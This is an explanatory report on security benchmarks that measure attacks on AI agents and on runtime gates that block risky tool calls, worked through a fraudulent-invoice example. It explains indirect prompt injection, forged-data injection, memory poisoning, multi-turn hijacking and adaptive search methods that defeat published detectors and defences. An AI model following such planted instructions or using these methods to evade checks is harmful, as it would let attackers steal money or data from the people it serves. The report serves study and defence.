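# Benchmarks of attackers against AI systems, and what they say about runtime gates

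## What attacker benchmarks and runtime gates are

An attacker benchmark is a security test that measures how often attacks on an AI system succeed when the adversary has a set goal, set access and a limit on effort. A runtime gate is a check that runs while an AI system works and can block, change or escalate an input, an output or an action. Researchers run the benchmarks in test environments, and operators put gates into the systems that people use. Both matter most when a language model can act through other software, such as a mail account or a payment system.

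### Agents, tool calls and one channel of text

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it can only write. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output and feeds the result into the next prompt. The processing often consists of running a function, or tool, that the model has picked. The model writes a tool call, which gives the function's name and inputs in an agreed format, and ordinary code reads the call and runs the function. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information (a search, a file read), from execution tools, which change something in the outside world (a sent email, a shell command).

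Suppose a small firm gives its bookkeeper an AI assistant that can read mail, pay invoices, send messages and edit files. The assistant's model only writes text, and a surrounding program carries out the actions. When the bookkeeper asks it to pay the invoice that a timber merchant sent this morning, the model writes a tool call to fetch the mail. The program runs the call and adds the invoice to the model's prompt. The model then writes a payment call with the payee's account and the amount, and the program runs that call to make the payment.

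When the model writes the payment call, its prompt is a single run of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the whole text of an invoice from outside the firm. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. Older computer systems had similar problems and mostly solved them. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. A 1980s standard fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. In databases, a programmer can similarly mark a value as data, and the database engine will then never execute it, whatever it contains.

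No such fix exists for a prompt. According to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, this is because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'" (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). Developers can put markers around outside content and train the model to give it less authority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that content, but it doesn't enforce a rule as a database does. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

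### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Outsiders exploit language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection when companies were first connecting chatbots to search engines and mailboxes. An attacker could put the instructions on a web page and wait for an agent to retrieve it, or send them in an email. The victim is often the user.

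In the bookkeeper example, an attacker emails the firm an invoice made to look like the timber merchant's. Among the ordinary lines, the attacker has included an instruction to send the money to an account the attacker holds. The attacker has no login and controls only this document. When the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the assistant fetches it, and the planted instruction enters the prompt along with the genuine request. The model may well ignore the instruction. If it doesn't, it writes a payment call with the attacker's account as payee, the program runs the call, and the bookkeeper gets a confirmation that the bill has been paid.

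*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot from mid-2025. An email with planted instructions could make the assistant leak sensitive data without the recipient doing anything.

The vocabulary is not entirely settled, as NIST also uses "jailbreaking" for a technique within indirect injection, in which planted text displaces the developer's instructions. Sorting attacks by attacker is more useful for defence, because it determines whom the system can trust. If the attacker is a third party, the user's request is honest, and a defence can compare the agent's actions against it. If the attacker is the user, the request is itself the attack, and a defence can check it only against the developer's rules. Benchmarks differ in the same way. AgentHarm, as *StepGuard* (2026) describes it, gives an agent openly malicious tasks in areas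 such as fraud and harassment and records whether it refuses them. AgentDojo gives the agent legitimate tasks and hides malicious instructions in the data.

### The parts of an attacker benchmark

An attacker benchmark consists of a scenario, an attacker, a defender, a budget and a success check. AgentDojo's banking tests include the published case most similar to the invoice example.

| Part | What it fixes | In AgentDojo's banking tests |
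|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The system's job, tools and data | A simulated bank with 11 tools and 16 legitimate user tasks, among them paying a bill that sits in a file |
| Attacker | The goal, and the places where the attacker can act | Nine goals, among them sending as much money as possible to the attacker; text planted where outsiders could plausibly write |
| Defender | The system under attack, with its defences | A model alone, or a model with an added defence such as an injection detector |
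| Budget | How many attempts, and how much effort | One planted text per case in the basic test; the best of several in a stronger one |
| Success check | The rule that decides whether the attacker won | Code that inspects the simulated bank after the run |

The test cases are every pairing of a user task with an attacker goal. The banking suite has 16 tasks and nine goals, which make 144 cases, and the four original suites (banking, travel booking, office work and the workplace chat service Slack) have 629 in total. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations. It is also still used on newer systems. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers.

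Debenedetti and colleagues check for success with ordinary code that looks at whether the money moved or the email went out. A language model judge would have been easier to extend to new tasks, but a planted instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The benchmark can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, a failed attack is poor evidence that the agent resisted it.

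The main result is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. If the attacker gets the money in 36 of the 144 banking cases, the ASR is 25%. ASR should be read alongside benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with its defences on, because an assistant that refuses every request would get the best possible ASR, 0%. An assistant that completes 12 of the 16 banking tasks when nobody is attacking has a benign utility of 75%.

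An ASR belongs to the whole arrangement of five parts, and it can swing a long way when one of them changes. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-4o, then a leading model, the attack worked in 92% of the Slack cases, where the attacker wrote a large share of everything the agent read. For one goal in the travel suite it never worked. That goal required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also to email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one of the two, which the check counted as a failure for the attacker. (Repeated attempts change the figure again.)

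### Three meanings of "attacker capability"

People who write about AI security use "attacker capability" for three separate things: the access an attacker is assumed to have in a threat model, the skill of whoever produces the attacks, and the ability of an AI system to break into ordinary computers. A threat model is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, control and resources.

NIST uses the phrase to mean access. Its list includes control over some of the training data, the ability to send the model queries, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read, and control of the model itself. The invoice attacker can only alter a document, and having a better writer would not change that access.

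The attacker's writing skill also affects the result. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four phrasings of the planted text, keeping the positions and goals the same. The phrasing made a large difference, and choosing the most effective of the four for each task raised the success rate by a further 10%. So a low ASR has at least two possible explanations, a strong defence or a weak attacker, and the number alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

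*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can attack ordinary software. It contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and it must write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The best systems managed about 20% in 2025; by August 2026 the security company TrendAI (2026) was claiming 97% for its own. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the exercise to finding the flaws and patching them. Developers publish CyberGym scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. The scores don't measure how well an agent resists attack, because nobody attacks it in the test, though readers could mistake them for security ratings. A system could reproduce all 1,507 flaws and still pay a fraudster because of one sentence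 in an invoice. Whether it would do so depends on the attacker's access and skill, and on the safeguards in place.

### What a gate does

A developer can try to prevent the bad payment by training the model. NIST lists several methods, including teaching a model to rank the developer's instructions above text from a web page. Training changes what the model tends to write, and the change applies wherever the model is used. A runtime gate leaves the model unchanged and makes a decision about a particular event, such as a message, an answer or a payment. It protects only the events that pass through it.

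Training and a gate on actions can work together, but training relies on the model usually behaving, while the gate assumes that it will eventually misbehave. Where tools are involved, David C favors the gate. He asks designers to concentrate on fixed safeguards, outside the language model, that limit what the system can do, because an attacker who confuses the model effectively gains control of its tools. This argument is weaker for gates that are themselves learned models, since an attacker can try to fool those too.

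A gate on actions checks a tool call after the model writes it and before the program runs it. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gateway for coding agents. When the agent proposes an action, a small adapter holds it until the gateway returns allow, block or defer.

The firm could add a gate that checks the assistant's payments against a list of approved supplier accounts. When the same false invoice arrives, the planted sentence again leads the model to write the same payment call. Before the program runs the call, the gate looks for the account number on the list. The attacker's account is not there, so the gate stops the payment and refers it to the bookkeeper, who rings the timber merchant.

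The gate did not have to recognise the planted sentence, so it would also have stopped a cruder fraud in which the invoice contained a false account number but no instruction. Kim and colleagues class that separately, as malicious data injection. The payee check does nothing about a planted instruction to message the firm's customer list to a stranger, because no payment takes place. It will also wrongly block the first genuine invoice from a new supplier, and someone will have to make a phone call to sort it out. The payee list should be stored where the assistant cannot write to it, because this assistant edits files, and an attacker who knew about the check could have it add an account to the list before asking for the money.

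Instead of checking the payee, the firm could take away tools that the task does not need. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a tool filter that made the model choose its tools before it read any outside content, which cut the ASR to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools that the user's task required were also sufficient for the attack. Paying an invoice has the same problem, because the assistant needs the payment tool and the honest call differs from the fraudulent one only in its arguments.

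A benchmark measures which attacks succeed under stated conditions, while a gate makes a decision on each live event, so neither replaces the other. Suppose the firm's developers run all 144 banking cases against the assistant with its payee check in place, and the attacker never gets paid. That result shows how the system fares against those attacks at that budget, but the gate still has to deal with the invoice that arrives on Thursday. The gate's own log is a bad guide to how well the gate works. It lists the payments that the gate stopped, but a fraudulent payment that the gate let through looks like any other payment. Measuring the rate of such misses requires a test in which somebody knows beforehand which cases are attacks.

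Researchers therefore put the gate inside the benchmark. *StepGuard* places a learned guard model just before tool execution in AgentDojo and measures both attack success and task completion. ClawSentry's evaluation does the same with a gateway on SkillInject, a benchmark in which malicious instructions can hide inside an otherwise legitimate task. For those hidden instructions, with the Codex agent running on GPT-5.4, the gateway cut the attack success rate from 39.55% to 2.61%, while the task success rate fell only from 83.78% to 83.05%. These results apply to the attacks in that set. They don't cover jailbreaks, because ClawSentry's threat model excludes a user's attacks on the model that never reach a tool.

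## What the benchmark lets the attacker see, touch and spend

A benchmark's threat model has four settings: the goal (what the attacker wants to happen), knowledge (what the attacker knows beforehand and can learn from the system's responses), control (which inputs the attacker can write or alter) and budget (how many attempts the attacker gets and what resources they take). In the invoice fraud, the attacker's goal is a payment to their own account. They know the name of one supplier, control one document, and can send perhaps a handful of invoices before somebody at the firm gets suspicious.

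Researchers described attackers in much this way before anyone built agents on language models. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems, such as spam filters, by how the attacker influences the system, how narrowly the attacker aims, and what sort of damage results. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues set out the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability before they tested a classifier. In one case, a detector for malicious PDF files, they assumed that an attacker could add objects to a file but couldn't safely remove any, and they capped the number of changes. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still sorts attacks by goal, capability and knowledge, among other things. For generative models, it lists the attacker's broad goals as loss of availability, loss of integrity, loss of privacy, and misuse.

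Biggio's scheme treats the limit on an attacker's effort as part of the attacker's capability. For language models, that limit should be a separate setting, since another attempt may take no more effort than sending another email.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and can calculate how a small change to the text would shift the model's output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes back. Some black-box attackers get a score, such as a probability or a grade, and can tell when a failed attempt came close. Others see only the answer or the action, so a near miss may look like a hopeless attempt.

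The invoice sender sees even less. The assistant replies to the bookkeeper, so the sender learns only whether the money arrives. But the sender may be able to test invoices beforehand. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could learn the internal data format of somebody else's agent. The attacker can read the code if it is open, and otherwise can often run the same product on a private machine and intercept its traffic. A fraudster who buys the same assistant the firm uses could likewise try invoices on it and send the firm only one that worked.

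Papers label the attacker's access differently. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker who can read the agent's written reasoning. That attacker doesn't have the weights, so in this report's terms the access is black-box with unusually informative outputs.

Extra knowledge sometimes helps an attacker very little. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an attack on GPT-4o whose planted text could address the model and the user by name. It succeeded in 45.8% of cases without names and in 47.7% with both names right. Getting the user's name wrong cut the rate to 23.2%, and getting the model's name wrong cut it to 23.7%, so an attacker who isn't sure of the names does better to leave them out.

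### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

In AgentDojo the attacker controls marked places in content that tools return, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page. Debenedetti and colleagues choose these places using a known correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, which shows what the agent will need to read. This favors the attacker, because in a real mailbox the agent may never open the email that contains the planted text. The benchmark also does not limit the length or format of the planted text, though Debenedetti and colleagues list such limits as a possible improvement. The attacker's goals take between one and twenty steps and range from sending a harmless email to leaking a login code.

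The number of cases depends on the version. The 2024 paper has 629, built from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) reports 949 cases in version 1.2.2, with the same 97 user tasks. The 320 new cases all come from the Workspace suite (email, calendar and file storage), which has 40 user tasks and went from six attacker goals to 14. *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark in the US government's data catalogue, contributed new Workspace goals about mass data theft.

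Workspace made up 38% of the cases in 2024 and makes up 59% now, while the Slack suite, where the attack on GPT-4o nearly always worked, has shrunk from 17% to 11%. A model's overall ASR could therefore change even if the model behaved the same way on every case.

The software around the model also affects the ASR. The benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues has a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. With the same style of attack, GPT-4o has an ASR of 47.69% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in the Inspect version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two figures are close, at 7.31% and 8.5%. According to the Inspect documentation, the US and UK institutes have developed stronger attacks than the public one but have not released them.

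In InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues published in 2024, the tester gives the model a single tool result that already contains the planted text, so the model doesn't have to plan a route through several tools. The benchmark has 1,054 cases, more than either version of AgentDojo, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found only 17 distinct user tasks among them. They ran the same undefended models on both benchmarks. GPT-4o had an ASR of 23.24% on InjecAgent and 45.63% on AgentDojo, and GPT-5.4 had 11.95% and 33.23%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps are wide, and both models resisted attacks more often on InjecAgent, even though it has more cases.

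### One model call at a time

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, narrow the test to a single model call. Most of them work at Lakera, which sells defences against these attacks, and two co-authors are at the UK AI Security Institute. A language model can be treated as keeping no memory between calls, so whatever it uses to choose the next step is in the prompt for that step. Their benchmark, b3, relies on this to freeze an agent at a risky moment, insert an attack and grade what the model writes next, without running the rest of the agent.

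A threat snapshot is a frozen moment in an agent's work. It records the agent's job and current state, the full prompt, the attacker's goal, a rule for inserting the attack text and a rule for grading the output between 0 and 1. In one example, a coding assistant has just read a file of project rules and is about to write code. The attacker has altered that file and wants the finished code to include a malicious software package.

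The benchmark covers ten applications at three levels of protection: a minimal system prompt, a more careful prompt (with more harmless data around it where relevant), and the minimal prompt plus a check in which the same model acts as judge. The attacks came from a game in which 947 players each attacked one of seven models and saw a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt, which is black-box access with scores. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 passed the threshold of 75. The researchers sent those to all seven models and kept the best seven for each application and level, 210 in all.

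b3 tests a new model with 210 fixed texts, and unlike with those players, nobody reads the model's response and tries again. Each snapshot receives 21 texts, five times each, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The selected attacks averaged a score of 0.56, while those in the public dataset, from which the researchers removed the strongest attacks, averaged 0.18. A developer who downloads the public set is therefore testing against much weaker attacks than those behind the published rankings.

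Testing a single call takes few enough resources that Bazinska and colleagues could compare 34 models. They found that models usually resisted attacks better with reasoning switched on, and that larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones. But they acknowledge that when a document carries the attack, the snapshot starts with that document already in the prompt, so it can't measure how often a real agent would fetch it. They also argue that a model that is weak against one-step attacks will be weak against longer ones. That may well be right, but a model that resists one-step attacks could still fail against longer ones.

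### Attacks over many turns

AgentLAB gives the attacker more steps. Jiang and colleagues assembled 644 cases in 28 environments, some of them from AgentDojo, and built five types of attack.

The attacker is the user in two of these types. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent to do a forbidden task over several messages, often using an invented role. In tool chaining, the user splits the task into tool calls that each look harmless.

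In the other three, the attacker works through the agent's environment. Objective drifting uses repeated hints, such as product descriptions that draw a shopping agent away from the cheapest item it was told to find. In task injection, planted texts lead the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through plausible intermediate steps. Memory poisoning plants a false user preference, which the agent stores and then acts on in a later session.

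The turn limits range from five for task injection to 20 for tool chaining. Other language models plan the attack, write the texts and revise them. Jiang and colleagues compared task injection with a single planted message to see what the longer format adds. The success rate rose from 2.08% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o, but stayed at 0% against Claude 4.5. Tool chaining succeeded against the same Claude model in 73.3% of cases, so a tester who had tried only planted content would have missed its main weakness.

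Besides having more turns, the task-injection attacker can read the agent's tool calls and reasoning and rewrite the planted texts accordingly, so it gains knowledge as well as turns. When Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns separately from the number of rewriting steps, for intent hijacking and task injection on two models, turns had the larger effect. An outsider who emails invoices to a firm normally cannot read the reasoning of the firm's assistant, although rehearsing on a copy of the assistant might reveal something similar.

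| Benchmark | Attack surface | Attacker's knowledge | Attempts allowed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Emails, files, web pages and other content that tools return | Names of user and model in the default attack; no feedback | One text per case, or the best of several | Code finds the attacker's goal fulfilled in the simulated environment |
| InjecAgent | One tool result, fed directly to the model | Texts written in advance; no feedback | One text per case | The agent carries out the attacker's action |
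| b3 | One model call: the user's message, or documents, files and tool definitions | Players saw scores from 0 to 100; no feedback in the replay | 21 fixed texts per snapshot, five runs each | A grade from 0 to 1 for closeness to the attacker's goal |
| AgentLAB | The user's messages, or content and memories that the agent reads | The agent's actions and responses, in some attacks also its reasoning | 5 to 20 turns, with revision | An evaluator, such as a language model, finds the malicious task completed |

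### What a narrow threat model hides

A test of instructions planted in tool outputs covers one kind of content in one kind of place. The content and the place can both change while the rest of the benchmark stays much the same.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* varied only where the attacker's text appeared. The researchers added a tool under the attacker's control to AgentDojo and put identical text either in the tool's output or in its description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. Gemini-3-Flash did what the attacker wanted in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and in 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 54.9% with the text in the output and 6.8% with it in the description. For the median of the 13 models, the rate in the worse of the two places was only 1.4 points higher than in the usual test. But in 35 of the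 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one place was less safe in the other, so a buyer who wanted the safer of two models could easily have picked the wrong one.

Choi and colleagues changed the kind of content the attacker injects, in an attack they call agent data injection. When an assistant fetches an email, the sender's address is fairly trustworthy because the mail service supplies it, but the body is not, because the sender writes it. The model receives both in one run of text, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. The attacker writes a body that imitates this structure, and the model mistakes part of it for a separate record with a trustworthy origin.

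Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay only invoices that the managing director has approved. The attacker sends an email containing an invoice and, in the same body, what looks like a second email from the director approving it. Nothing in the email tells the assistant to disobey anyone. The assistant follows the bookkeeper's instruction but relies on a forged approval. An invoice with the wrong account number is a different case, because the model correctly sees the number as something the sender wrote.

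Choi and colleagues also state the difference formally. Let I be the instructions in the prompt, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always enters through U. The model behaves almost as if A had been part of I when a planted instruction works, and almost as if A had been part of T when planted false data works. A defence can keep U completely separate from I without doing anything to separate U from T.

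A database follows exact rules about punctuation, so altering the punctuation in an attacker's text can stop that text from passing as a real record. A language model only estimates where a record ends, so it can still accept the forgery. In tests on JSON, a common format for tool results, GPT-5.2 accepted imitations with altered or plainly wrong punctuation 35.8% to 43.3% of the time.

For the full agent test, Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo without added defences. Of AgentDojo's 935 existing cases of planted instructions, 0.2% (about two) succeeded. They then wrote 108 attacks for the same environments using planted false data, and 49.1% of those succeeded.

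Several added defences did little to stop the attacks. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming text, caught 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 false-data attacks. AlignmentCheck, a model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108, an understandable mistake because the actions did match the request. It referred the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one. IsolateGPT, which has the agent plan before it reads outside data, left the attack success rate at 40.7%. Progent's rules on tool calls lowered it to 22.2%. Only the strictest setting of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every attack. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

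The 0.2% and 49.1% figures are hard to compare directly. The 108 attacks were new and purpose-built, whereas AgentDojo's attack has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train their models against it. Success was also defined more broadly in the false-data test and could include a wrong final answer. In some of the attacks, a fake transaction ended up in a total, which is bad but is not a stolen payment. The 0.2% rate also doesn't hold for recent OpenAI models in every test with planted instructions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured 33.23% for GPT-5.4, though they had turned its reasoning off and their setup differed in other ways.

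The weakness also exists outside the simulator. Choi and colleagues got three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click a button of the attacker's choice after reading a forged page element in a product review. They got three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) to run an attacker's command with a comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer. The click attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random labels that an attacker can't easily predict. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

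### What a score licenses

An attack success rate (ASR) applies only to the attacker, attack surface and budget tested. Under AgentDojo's existing attacks, one GPT-5.2 agent with no added defences carried out instructions planted in tool results in about two of 935 cases. This does not establish the much broader claim that GPT-5.2 resists indirect prompt injection, which the false-data result contradicts.

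If a weak attacker succeeds in half the cases, an attacker with the same goal but more knowledge, control or budget can expect to succeed in at least half, because they can ignore the extra and repeat what the weaker attacker did. This assumes that the extra knowledge is correct and the attacker uses it sensibly. A low score for a weak attacker doesn't show that a stronger one would also score low. If the firm's supplier advertises a 0% attack success rate for single planted instructions, the bookkeeper has learned very little about how the assistant would handle an invoice with a forged approval inside it, or a fraudster who has spent a week practising on the same assistant.

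## How attacks are found: fixed lists, automated search and people

A fraudster who practises on the assistant for a week is running a search. They write an invoice, try it, see how close it came to a payment, and use that to write the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind as the common structure of most adaptive attacks on language models. A program, another language model or a crowd of people can run the loop. An attack success rate (ASR) may be low only because the search stopped early or got poor feedback.

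The word "adaptive" covers two abilities, and a strong attacker has both. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them. The first is knowing how the defence works and planning around it. The second is revising the attack text after each response, which an attacker can do without knowing anything about the defence.

### Search methods and the feedback they need

A fixed attack set, such as b3's 210 texts, needs no feedback from the system being tested, because the tester only replays it. This makes tests cheap and repeatable, and lets testers use the same attacks on every system. But attacks that worked on the models of the time may not work on newer ones, and developers can train against any that are public.

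Gradient search needs white-box access. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a string of filler tokens beside the attacker's instruction. Let x be that string, f the rest of the prompt, C(f, x) the whole prompt with x in its place, and y a reply the attacker wants, such as a sentence agreeing to make the payment. GCG looks for the x that maximizes P(y | C(f, x)), the probability that the model writes y. It uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps would raise that probability, tries a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats. The finished string mostly looks like gibberish. The search gets fine-grained feedback because the probability changes slightly even when the attack is far from working.

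In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns what succeeds. For each goal, it writes a group of candidate texts. A candidate gets a reward r of 1 if the target does what the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. Training then scores each candidate relative to its group as A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight candidates succeed, those two get A ≈ 1.73 and the other six get A ≈ −0.58. Training then makes texts like the successful two more likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing from them. The method can work without the target's weights, but it needs some early successes or a score that rewards near misses.

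A language model can lead a search for attacks without any change to the attacker's weights. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one model writes several candidate attacks and another uses the target's responses to grade how close each came to succeeding. The program keeps the most promising candidates and generates variations on them. Genetic versions keep a larger population of candidates and use the model to mutate them. Both methods need only the target's responses, although the grades give the search more information than a plain yes or no. The grader can be wrong. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the grader recognised every successful attack on the small model Qwen3-4B, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful really were.

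People can use the same responses that automated search uses, and can work with fewer of them. They can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try an unrelated idea.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Researchers had reason to expect that programs would be the best attackers, because a simple program that follows the gradient breaks defences for image classifiers far more reliably than any person can. Text is harder to search, because it changes in whole tokens and a small change in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a string of only 20 tokens. They recommend methods that work directly on text.

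Most papers that proposed defences for language models had tested them with fixed attack sets, or with general-purpose search programs that used little compute. Nasr and colleagues, many of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, took 12 of these defences and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to beat it. These adaptive attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero.

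| Family | Defence | Attack | ASR under automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
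| Detectors | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The prompting defences change what the model reads. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. In one successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching, the planted text presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this attack, because the attacker's task still looks like a step towards fulfilling that request.

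MetaSecAlign's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed quickly. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers searched for attacks as part of training, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

A detector is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, so these results are directly relevant to detector gates. The attacker in these tests received the detector's verdict and confidence score. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office notes, and a detector strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.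 None of the 12 defences was a policy gate.

Most of the attacker's success against MELON did not depend on knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. An attacker who did not know about MELON found texts that worked only in the real run, and reached a 76% success rate. With full knowledge of the design, the attacker reached 95% by making the planted instruction conditional on the type of request.

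Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Because the participants' results were pooled, this doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the search program.

Nasr and colleagues say that the ASRs in the table are not comparable across defences, because the researchers mostly followed the test in each defence's original paper. PIGuard's 71% and MELON's 76%, for example, are not a reason to choose PIGuard over MELON.

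The study also deliberately ignores the resources an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken by a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours, which is the normal standard in computer security. A fraudster after one timber merchant's invoice may not have the cluster and will almost certainly not see the detector's confidence score, so it is reasonable to expect lower success rates from ordinary criminals. That doesn't justify trusting the original near-zero figures, because participants in the competition broke every defence they attacked, even with limited information and feedback.

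### What the attacker learns between attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much more successful a language model is as an attacker when it can try again. In each of the benchmark's 21 scenarios, a defending model does a job such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of what the defender reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds. After each round, it sees the defender's response and the scorer's feedback, then writes a new text. The defender remembers nothing between rounds, like an assistant that a fraudster can restart at will.

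Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves. Each pairing ran five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. After one round, the ASR was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By round 15, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising when the battles stopped.

Some of this gap comes from the scenarios, which Jain and colleagues revised while building the benchmark so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. On tasks without this adjustment, the first round would probably account for more of the successes.

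The extra attempts would have helped much less without feedback. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, all attackers had 15 attempts. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 battles, while those without this history won none of 36, a result compatible with a true win rate of almost 10%.

Memory can help the defender too. In another experiment on three scenarios, Opus had an ASR of 57.4% against defenders that started fresh each time and 31.5% against defenders that kept the whole conversation. Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker instructions written for a defender with memory, and the ASR fell further, to 14.8%. An assistant that opens a new session for every invoice doesn't get this benefit.

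Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues counted the distinct inputs that succeeded against each defender. The best single attacker found 15 against Opus, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini, while all three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53. The three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many, but they fought three times as many battles. Some of the increase would probably have occurred if the best attacker had fought the extra battles.

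To test how well successful attacks keep working, Jain and colleagues replayed the unchanged texts from 62 battles the attacker had won. The replays succeeded in 67.2% of trials on the model originally beaten and in 11.8% on the other two models. A fixed attack set built against one model may therefore be a poor test of another. Success also depended on which model the attack had first beaten: attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

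Opus and Gemini are weak in different scenarios, which the overall rates don't show. In one scenario, a coding assistant's prompt contains an earlier user's password. In a larger repeat of that test, Opus revealed the password in 30 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. In another scenario, a paper's author submits a rebuttal that falsely claims authority over the review. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

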